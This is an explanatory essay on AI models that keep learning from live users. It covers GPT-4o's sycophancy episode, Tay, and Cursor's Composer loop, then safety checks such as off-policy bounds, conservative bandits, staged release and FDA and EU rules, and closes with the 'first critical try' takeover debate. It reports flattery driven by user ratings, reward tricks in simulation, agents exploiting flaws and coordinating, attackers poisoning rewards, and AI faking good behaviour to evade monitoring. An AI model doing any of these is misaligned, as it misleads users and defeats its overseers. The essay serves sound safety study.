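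Among other changes, this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because they can favor agreeable answers.

A small change in the weight given to user ratings can change which answer training favors. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users rate them 0.3 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer gets the higher total, 0.78 to 0.74. At 30%, the flattering answer does, 0.76 to 0.72, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

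Human reviewers tried the model before its release, and some told OpenAI that its behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it because of those results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was not an independent check, because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win.

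The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore fully deployed for about two days before the first fix and about four days before it was gone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality. A harm to one in 100,000 of them would have affected 5,000 people.

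The blogger Simon Willison compared OpenAI's explanation of the personality bug to a good report on a service outage, though he had found the company's first statement thin (Willison, 2025). The comparison fits the repair, since OpenAI restored an older version. It fits detection less well, because a server outage sets off alarms and prompts immediate complaints, while users may give flattery a thumbs-up.

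The model's weights did not change during those four days, so users' ratings of its flattery could not make it more sycophantic. If OpenAI had been retraining on ratings every five hours, it would have updated the model about nine times between Friday evening and Sunday evening, each time using thumbs-up ratings from people who had just enjoyed the flattery.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a system corrupted by its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Over about 16 hours, Tay posted about 96,000 tweets, including racist and sexist messages and Holocaust denial, before Microsoft took it offline.

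Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes how the company prepared its chatbot Tay for release with filters, user studies with diverse groups and stress tests under a variety of conditions. Microsoft also had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and wanted to know whether such a bot would do as well in a very different culture. Within a day of Tay's launch on Twitter, it was clear that XiaoIce's good record had not predicted how Tay would fare there.

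Tay may not have learned its behavior in the way Composer does. Ingram (2016), in Fortune, quoted Microsoft's explanation that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". At the launch, Fortune (2016) had reported that Tay would record its conversations with users to tailor its speech to each one. Tay could have done this by storing notes, without changing any weights. Many of the worst tweets came from users who told Tay to repeat after them, and it is not publicly known whether that ability was built in or learned. Tay shows how quickly the public can find a fault, but it is weak evidence about the dangers of updating weights.

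The incident shows a weakness in the exposure formula, which assumes that users come across faults by chance. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, and people who know which message triggers a fault can trigger it every time, even if the fault rate among ordinary users is one in a million.

Attackers may also be able to train a model that learns from live users, since anyone whose reactions become rewards has some influence on its weights. Large batches dilute this influence, so a thousand hostile accounts among a million users would barely affect how a coding agent handles common tasks. But they could supply most of the data on a subject that almost nobody else raises.

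| System | Did live use change the weights? | How fast? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Yes | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | No specific fault reported |
| Composer | Yes | About every five hours | Broken tool calls, needless questions |
| GPT-4o | Only through later updates | Five major updates in about a year | Sycophancy |
| Tay | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Offensive tweets within a day |

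### Other live-learning systems in 2026

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* identifies two obstacles to making this kind of learning practical for more products. The company that trains a model usually can't access the environments where customers use it, and those environments return text, such as an error message, instead of a numerical reward. The paper's method extracts lessons from the deployed model's experience, trains them into its weights, and redeploys the improved model to gather more experience.

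*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model using the messages users send after receiving an answer. If a user writes that the answer ignored an instruction, the method compares the original answer with what the model would have written had it already seen the complaint, and trains the model toward the second. This improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without reducing other abilities. The messages came from WildChat, a collection of recorded conversations. Starting with recorded conversations is safer than learning from live users, but it doesn't test what happens when each new version of the model changes what users write next. The method might also teach a model to give way whenever a user objects, even when the user is wrong.

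Live learning may soon reach larger models. Cursor is now part of SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. In July, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the first result of their joint training. If SpaceX applied Cursor's live loop to a general chatbot, the rewards would come not only from coding but also from conversations about health, politics and personal trouble, where a user's approval is the least reliable guide.

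### What real users reveal

The best argument for live learning is that some faults appear only in real use. Cassano says that Composer can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks it has learned for earning reward there. A clean result in simulation may therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats customers. Even after its bad experience, OpenAI still said that real-world use helps it spot problems its tests miss, such as changes in tone. Microsoft drew the same conclusion from Tay and argued that AI developers have to learn from many people, often in public.

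Frequent small updates also make faults easier to trace and undo. OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, which made it hard to tell how much each contributed to the sycophancy. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours has less to search through when something goes wrong, and it can restore a version that is only hours old. This works for faults that appear suddenly, but a habit that grows slightly with each update may never cause a drop large enough for the tests to detect.

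Users are good judges of what they can see and care about at the time. They notice when Composer breaks their program, and they complain or undo the edit. They are much less likely to notice a security hole in code that runs without errors. Because that code stays in place, it would be a success by Cursor's measures, and a reward based on those measures would encourage the model to write more code like it. If someone exploits the hole a year later, the people harmed may never have used Cursor.

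Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs. Composer usually gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works in the background may get it only every few hours or less often, but the signal will be clearer because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Cassano expects that slower feedback will eventually force Cursor to lengthen its update cycle. Such an agent can also repeat a mistake for hours, in many users' projects at once, before any user checks its work.

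## Checks between an update and its users

Composer's live loop produces a new version every few hours, so any check on an update has to fit into that time or continue after release. The earliest check, called off-policy evaluation, needs no new users because it estimates how a new policy would perform from records of what the old one did.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Suppose a coding assistant answers each request with either a short edit or a long one. The old policy chose the short edit 90% of the time. In a log of 1,000 requests, users kept 540 of the 900 short edits (60%) and 80 of the 100 long ones (80%), which is 62% of all edits. Engineers want to know what share users would keep under a new policy that chooses each kind half the time. The 62% average is misleading here because only 10% of the logged edits were long.

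Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each record according to how much more likely the new policy is to make the same choice:

weight = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is a policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. A short edit gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 5/9, and a long one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. With a reward of 1 for each edit the user kept, the estimate is

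(540 × 5/9 + 80 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.70

This matches the direct calculation, 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80%. But each long edit now counts five times, so chance affects the estimate more. If users had happened to keep 72 long edits instead of 80, the estimate would have been 0.66.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) multiplies a rollout's total reward by the weights of all its steps, so small differences compound. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each logged action, a 100-step rollout gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few rollouts can therefore determine the whole estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) lists high variance and failure on long tasks as the method's main drawbacks, and *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value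 Iteration* (2020) notes that a tight guarantee of this kind can take 10 million rollouts. That probably rules out the method for an agent that runs hundreds of commands per task.

More data from the old policy doesn't help with actions it never took. Suppose the new policy deletes a file on 10% of requests and splits the rest equally between short and long edits. The log contains no deletions to reweight, so the estimate is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.63, which treats every deletion as scoring zero. If a deletion scores −10, the true average is −0.37.

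Thomas and colleagues rescale rewards so that the worst possible outcome is 0. An action missing from the log then counts as the worst possible one, so the estimate errs on the low side. In the example, the estimate is exactly −0.37 if the worst possible outcome is losing 10 points. But the designers have to know how bad the worst outcome could be, and the estimate gives the new policy no credit for a good action that nobody has tried.

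### Releasing an update only if a lower bound is high enough

An estimate can look good by chance, so Thomas and colleagues designed an algorithm that proposes a new policy only when the data support it strongly:

1. It sets aside four fifths of the logged rollouts for a final test.
2. It searches the remaining fifth for one candidate policy that it expects to do well and pass the test.
3. From the test rollouts, it calculates a lower bound on the candidate's average performance. The bound should be too high with probability at most δ, for example 5%.
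4. If the bound reaches a level the user has chosen, such as the current policy's performance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise the current policy stays.

It tests only one candidate because each additional test is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. If engineers tested 20 bad policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

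The strictest version of the bound assumes nothing about how the weighted rewards are distributed. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to get out of a valley, it produced improvements from 900 rollouts. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, produced them from as few as 50, but it can exceed the permitted error rate. It didn't do so in the tests, where the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in a gridworld or an advertising task based on a large company's data.

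The 5% applies to each update separately. The original paper understated the combined risk, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it to at most kδ over k updates. For a company that updates every five hours, this limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days. The company would need a δ of about 0.003% per update to keep the total at 5% for a year. With the strictest bound, this requires only about three times as much data per update, because the data needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. However, the guarantee also requires fresh test data after every accepted update.

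*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar test to a driving policy. A candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, so the standard rises with each accepted update.

The guarantee has two weaknesses that matter for products that learn from users. It assumes that the future resembles the logged past, but users may change their behavior, partly in response to the model. It also concerns average performance, which rare disasters hardly affect, as in Composer's live training.

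### Limits on the size of one update

Like Constrained Policy Optimization's trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy keeps estimates from old data reliable. A standard result, which *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022) describes, has roughly this form:

improvement ≥ estimated gain − c × distance between the policies

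The distance measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the old policy encounters. If the estimated gain exceeds the penalty, the new policy must be better than the old one.

Thomas and colleagues limit the change by mixing the old policy with a new one. If the new policy's share is 50% and the old policy took some action 40% of the time, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. They do this mainly to stop the search from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset.

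Small steps still add up. If each update replaces 5% of the current policy, the original's share falls to 36% after 20 updates. The distance also doesn't reflect what an action does. Raising the probability of deleting a database from zero to one in 10,000 hardly changes the distance, but with a million requests a day it would cause about 100 deletions a day.

### Conservative bandits

Logs cover only what the old policy tried, so a company that wants something better eventually has to experiment on live users. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) limit how much reward such experiments can lose. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards, as in the earlier choice between a steady action and a gamble. Their example is a fictional company that wants to try new website designs but can never afford to fall more than 10%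 behind the revenue its existing design would have earned.

Let μ₀ be the average reward of the existing design, or default, and μ(aₛ) the average reward of the action taken in round s. The requirement is

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t for every round t

where α is the permitted loss, here 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the budget, and it must never go below zero.

If the default earns 0.5 per round and the agent must average at least 0.45, each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested design might earn nothing, so one round with it could use up 0.45. The agent therefore has to use the default nine times before its first experiment. If later data show that the new design earns at least 0.3, a round with it counts as using at most 0.15, which three rounds with the default can cover. Once the lower estimate of the new design's earnings passes 0.45,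 the agent can use it any number of times.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the action with the highest plausible reward. It then calculates what the budget would be after that action, using low estimates for everything except the default. If the budget would stay at or above zero, it takes the action. Otherwise, it uses the default. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, the algorithm satisfies the requirement in every round. They also show that it learns much more efficiently than an algorithm that saves up a large budget before exploring.

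When the limit applies to total reward, an agent that has done well so far can do badly for a long time. After 10,000 rounds with the default, the budget is 500, enough for about 1,100 rounds in a row with no reward. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead requires every round to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the default's. This would forbid the blind first trial in the example, so an agent needs some way to predict the reward of an untried action. Actual rewards can also fall below the limit when expected rewards meet it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives, for uses such as health care and investment.

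Wu and colleagues also assume that the default is always available and works as well as before. That assumption fails if a new policy reaches states from which even the baseline policy struggles to recover, a risk that *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns about. A website can go back to its old design the next day, but switching back to an old agent won't restore customer records that the new one deleted.

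### Regression tests and staged release

Software companies commonly use simpler checks. A regression test runs the new version on a fixed set of tasks to see whether it has become worse at anything the old version could do. The company can add a task for each fault it finds, so that it doesn't return unnoticed. But comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. If every update is allowed to be 1% worse than the last, the fiftieth can be almost 40% worse than the original.

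In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users, often chosen at random, and compares them with everyone else before releasing it more widely. Suppose 1% of users receive an update with a fault that harms one user in 10,000 on the first day. By the rule of three, that group must include about 30,000 people for a 95% chance that the fault affects at least one of them, so the company needs about 3 million users in total. On average, the fault then harms three people on the first day, compared with 300 if everyone had received the update.

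One case is enough only if someone reports it and it clearly comes from the update. Suppose one user in 1,000 already loses some work each day, and the fault raises this to 1.1 in 1,000. The company has to distinguish the increase from chance. If it accepts a false alarm on 5% of harmless updates and wants an 80% chance of catching this one, the number of users it needs in the 1% group is about

(1.64√p₀ + 0.84√p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²

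where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. This comes to about 640,000, which means 64 million users in total.

| Users harmed by the fault | Needed in the 1% group if one case is enough | Needed if one user in 1,000 already has a similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 640,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6.2 billion |

Even a very large company can therefore miss rare faults. These faults also take time to appear. If 1% of Cursor Tab's traffic used a new version, a fault affecting one request in a million would occur only about once every six hours, and the next version would usually be released before it appeared.

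Waiting longer catches more faults, but some harms appear too late for any practical wait to catch, such as a security hole that attackers find a year later. A staged release limits how many people use the new version, but it doesn't limit the damage a single use can do, as when Mythos 5 published its malicious package in one test run.

### Automatic rollback

With automatic rollback, a monitoring program restores the previous version when a measurement such as the crash rate crosses a set limit. It can do this within minutes, even on a Friday night, which reduces the last term in the exposure formula. But the program reacts only to what it measures, so a rollback triggered by low user ratings would not have stopped GPT-4o's sycophantic update, which users in the A/B test seemed to like.

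If the model learns from live use, the company also has to discard the training data that the faulty version produced, or the next update may bring the fault back. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo harm already done.

### Medical software in the United States

The maker of a medical device in the United States must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorize certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for AI software:

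- A description of each planned change, including whether people or the software itself will carry it out.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with pass marks set beforehand.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest release, to guard against slow decline. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for rolling back an update.

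One of its hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect instability stays within a set margin of the original's. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to claim that the product can do this, because the plan included no tests of prediction.

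These rules cover only software that legally counts as a medical device. Under FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a plan is optional, and manufacturers can still apply separately for each change. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan may face legal action, including seizure of the product. The version reissued in August 2025, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the plan's three parts and applies to all three main routes to market.

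The 2024 text covers devices that keep learning automatically and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for their updates. In November 2024, however, an FDA official said that the agency had authorized change plans but no adaptive AI device so far, Healthcare Dive reported. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to assess generative AI devices and monitor them after release. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

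### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act also lets companies plan changes in advance. A provider must show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. This process is called conformity assessment, and Article 43 requires a new one after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in service, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

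Article 15 requires providers to design live-learning systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring system that learned from its own past rejections could create this kind of feedback loop. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and lifts.

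Neither the FDA's rules nor the EU's high-risk duties would normally apply to Tab or Composer, because a code editor isn't a medical device and ordinary programming isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The user ratings that probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic resemble the feedback loops that Article 15 addresses, but a general chatbot falls under that article only if its intended uses include a high-risk one.

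## The argument that the first critical try must succeed

Staged releases, automatic rollbacks and change plans all depend on people noticing a bad update and undoing it. One of the best-known arguments about advanced AI concerns failures that would leave nobody able to do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, publishes online. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They write about superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task) and its alignment (whether it pursues what people intend).

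The first critical try is the first time an AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe if its alignment has failed. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers normally solve hard problems by trying something, watching it fail and correcting it.
2. At some level of capability, an AI system whose alignment has failed could kill everyone or take permanent control, and nobody could then correct the mistake.
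3. Developers can therefore test an alignment method safely only on systems too weak to do this, or in situations that give the system no chance to do it.
4. A method that works under those conditions may fail once the system has a real chance.
5. So alignment must succeed on the first critical try, without any earlier test under the same conditions.

Yudkowsky thinks people would find alignment methods that work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful AI that did something useful enough to keep others from destroying the world and had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects current methods to fall short of even that standard.

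The need to succeed the first time doesn't by itself make failure likely. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because someone who dies of poison can't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. The size of the danger therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

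### Why success might not carry over

A superintelligence could overpower the people overseeing it, which a weak system cannot do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing a weak system to testing a co-worker, Bob, as the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good behavior there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

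Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it could take over, and then see what it does. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that an AI that falls for fake weapons differs from one that builds real weapons and understands them in detail.

New abilities may also bring new problems. Yudkowsky's main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If about half of all alignment problems appeared only after this one, they would arise in systems that already had a reason to hide them.

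Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects an AI's beliefs more reliably than its goals. If an agent wrongly believes that a program will run, the program crashes and the agent learns. But if wanting to please graders and wanting to help users lead to the same actions, both goals earn the same reward, and training can't separate them. He concludes that abilities will carry over to new conditions further than alignment will. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored traits only for helping people leave descendants. The abilities it produced carried over to new tasks such as flying to the moon, but many people now use contraception to avoid having children.

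In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) discusses space probes, which engineers can't physically reach after launch. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years and could receive new software by radio. In November 1982, an update intended to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive a correction, and NASA lost it permanently. A company that relies on rolling back bad updates has the same weakness if an update can disable the rollback.

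Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in lower-stakes conditions similar enough to teach them what they needed. Yudkowsky's counterexample is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model.

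These stories show that good engineers can fail at a first try, but a few chosen cases can't show how often they do. Another of Yudkowsky's examples counts against his argument. In 1940, Germany got around the Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts, and France had no second chance. But as commenters on the essay pointed out, Germany's attack was also a single try, and it succeeded.

### Developers as explorers

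In the terms of safe exploration, the catastrophe is a trap, and developers are explorers as well as the AI system. They build a system whose behavior they can't fully predict, observe it, and use what they learn to build the next one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that a sufficiently thorough explorer ends up destroyed if destruction remains possible, which suggests that a field that tries every level of capability in turn could end in catastrophe. But the proof doesn't cover human institutions, which can decide to stop.

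Every method that keeps an exploring agent out of traps relies on outside knowledge, and developers lack some of the most useful kinds. An agent that asks for help needs a mentor who already acts safely, but nobody has yet built a safe superintelligence, so developers have no such mentor. Yudkowsky imagines getting the missing knowledge from a textbook written a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work. He thinks that with this book, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

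SafeOpt, the algorithm for choosing spinal stimulation, relies on a limit to how fast danger can rise between a tested setting and an untested one. Much of the dispute over the first critical try is about whether AI development has such a limit. A safe generation of AI is good evidence about the next if each generation differs only slightly from the last, but if danger can jump suddenly, earlier tests may give no sign of it.

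The comparison with exploration doesn't hold when an agent knowingly chooses harm. The robot on Island Navigation walked into the water because it hadn't learned what water did. A superintelligence would know what it was doing, and Yudkowsky writes that "their preferences are the problem". If it took over, only its developers would see this as the surprising result of an experiment.

This undermines several methods for safe exploration. An agent that wants to cause harm has no reason to ask a mentor for permission. Test records also become much weaker evidence of safety. The rule of three assumes that a fault has the same chance of appearing in every trial, but a system that behaves well until it can win will pass 3,000 trials as easily as a safe one.

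Shields are more robust because they block a dangerous action whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. But they can miss hazards that nobody included in the model. An agent that searches for these gaps will find more of them than one that explores at random. OpenAI's agents, for example, found previously unknown flaws in their package server.

Several developers are also exploring at once, and a mistake by any of them could harm everyone. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. One company's caution would then protect people only if its rivals were cautious too. Anthropic gave a related reason in August 2026 when it called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

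### Every update as another try

Engineers know when they must finish testing a space probe because it has a launch date, but an AI system that keeps learning may have no such date. Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. It could happen during training, if a rollout reaches real systems, or while a company is using the model internally. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI never meant to release it, so a safety review on release day would never have examined it.

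The danger remains even after the first critical try succeeds. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith counts each later move into a new kind of dangerous situation as another try that must succeed the first time. A model that keeps learning after deployment could make such moves often.

Suppose a very capable AI system gets a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor's coding agent does. That makes 8,760 / 5 = 1,752 updates a year. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through the year without one is

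0.999^1752 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and nobody has suggested that it applies to a code editor. To have a 99% chance of a year without failure, the risk per update would have to be about 1 in 174,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience alone would take more than 500,000 clean updates, or about 300 years. Confidence at that level has to come from understanding why the updates are safe.

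But the risks of successive updates are probably not independent, because the checkpoints share nearly all their training and the same people apply the same methods to each. Suppose the developers' alignment method has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case no update will ever cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that if the method is flawed, each update carries a risk of 1 in 500. The average risk of the first update is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of surviving the year rises to about 51%, because catastrophes happen only if the method is flawed.

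The rate could also fall as developers learn, or rise as the system becomes more capable. The table compares several possibilities.

| Risk of irreversible failure | Chance of none in 1,752 updates |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 for every update, independently | 17% |
| 50% chance of zero risk, otherwise 1 in 500 per update | 51% |
| 90% chance of zero risk, otherwise 1 in 100 per update | 90% |
| Starts at 1 in 1,000 and shrinks by 1% with each update | 90% |
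| Zero for 1,700 updates, then 1 in 50 for each of the last 52 | 35% |

Experience helps in some of these cases. In the second row, 1,000 updates without a failure would reduce the probability that the method is flawed from 50% to about 12%. Carlsmith likewise argues that success on the first critical try is evidence for the method and also provides a capable, safe AI that can help with later tries. In the last row, however, the first 1,700 updates go well because the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, so their success is no evidence that the other 52 will go well.

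A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that, over an endless series of independent tries, the risk per try must shrink faster than 1/n to leave any chance of never failing. This is correct, but the risk over a practical period can be small even when that condition isn't met. For example, if the risk of update n is 1/(1,000n), failure is eventually certain, but the chance of failure in the first year is only about 0.8%.

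### How much developers can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's list the month it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, but argues that developers can learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the need to succeed on that first try with an inability to learn beforehand.

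His main reason is that he expects capability to grow gradually. Developers will keep training their systems as the systems become more capable, so alignment won't have to survive one huge leap from weak systems to strong ones. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and training would weed out a system that held back. So people should see AIs do only slightly less impressive things before any AI can design molecular machines.

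Christiano also thinks researchers can study deception in advance. Deception does hide other problems, as Yudkowsky says, but once researchers have solved it they can see and study the rest. He expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it.

He finds human evolution a weak guide to training because developers can deliberately shape what they train, so he prefers the comparison with animal breeding. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the present range of human behavior, though the method might break down far beyond it.

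Christiano concedes that a sudden and permanent AI takeover, with little chance of resistance, is quite possible. He also concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has less effect on the scientific one.

In 2026, Yudkowsky replied that he had never denied the value of experiments, but thinks they won't teach enough. He also rejects gradual change as an answer, and the Maginot Line analogy supports this point better. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France didn't have time to study the first and rebuild its defenses before the next arrived.

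One commenter restated this in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. Control fails when the system drifts faster than the controller can correct it. On this view, gradual change makes a first critical try safer only if people learn and make repairs faster than the danger grows. Another commenter complained that the essay doesn't establish how much of what people learn from weaker AI will carry over to stronger AI, which is the question in dispute. That seems right, and Christiano's reply doesn't either.

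### Whether there will be warnings

The 2025 book revived the debate. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier criticized the book for relying on a sudden jump in capability. In a comment under a reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew part of the wording but maintained that the book's story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, made a similar objection in the discussion under his post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's story, an AI becomes dangerous after a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak doesn't believe an alignment method would work one day and completely fail after such a run. He expects a long sequence of models that do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. If later models were going to secretly pursue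 their own goals, earlier ones would probably try it and get caught. Humanity would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

Barak argues that for there to be no warning, an early model would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with future models, and wait for one of them to act. Its successors would also have to hide their aims perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. He finds this very unlikely.

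Yudkowsky answered in the same discussion that even if failures progress steadily from survivable to fatal, developers must still generalize from one to the other. Another participant added that developers may catch many scheming models and improve their monitoring each time, but they will find out whether it catches a model that can take over only when such a model exists. A third participant warned that researchers may mistake a falling rate of bad behavior for progress on its cause.

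Yudkowsky's argument that a gap exists doesn't depend on a sudden jump, because there will still be a first system that could win. But gradual change would make the gap smaller, which affects how likely a method is to fail there. A participant in the discussion noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Nobody has shown whether alignment methods would carry over like that machine or fail as Mars Observer did.

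This uncertainty also affects how strong a conclusion the argument supports. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book argued that a reader who doubts some steps in the book's argument should still see a double-digit chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that he was disputing the book's actual claim, which is much stronger than a 10% risk. He also wants to slow down any rapid, AI-driven growth in AI capability. The first three premises and the "may" in the fourth can justify serious concern, but concluding that ruin is nearly certain requires evidence that the method will probably fail.

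### Avoiding a critical try

Carlsmith asks whether there has to be a critical try. One arises when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. If power stays spread widely enough and defenses keep improving, no single AI may ever reach that position, and he thinks people should work toward this.

But AI would probably provide many of the defenses. For example, a company might need one superintelligent system to stop another from hacking it. Even if no system could take over alone, several might be able to do so together. Carlsmith therefore suggests research on preventing AI systems from coordinating. He also considers the possibility that systems could overwhelm people without coordinating, if they sought power separately but at about the same time, such as during a war.

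OpenAI's agents improvised message boards, which shows how hard it is to keep agents apart. Yudkowsky objects more generally that people also get only one try at a plan to have superintelligences police each other.

### Foreseeing danger without trying it

Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a capable agent can learn about tigers from a book. Developers can likewise foresee some of the dangers of AI without experiencing them. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith points out that he can be confident a close friend wouldn't kill him even though the friend has never had the chance. Developers can also study an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can study a friend. They can put it through a huge number of safe situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time, and see how each change in training affects the results.

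To rely on safe tests, developers must first rule out that the AI is faking good behavior. They would still have to show that it behaves well in dangerous situations, but it wouldn't be trying to mislead them. Carlsmith warns that safe tests become scarcer as AI grows more capable, since a system that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

Researchers may also learn to read an AI's plans from its internal workings. Yudkowsky objects that discovering that a medium-strength AI is planning murder doesn't enable developers to build a stronger one that isn't. He also argues that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect, much as the Road Runner agent learned to get past the Blocker.

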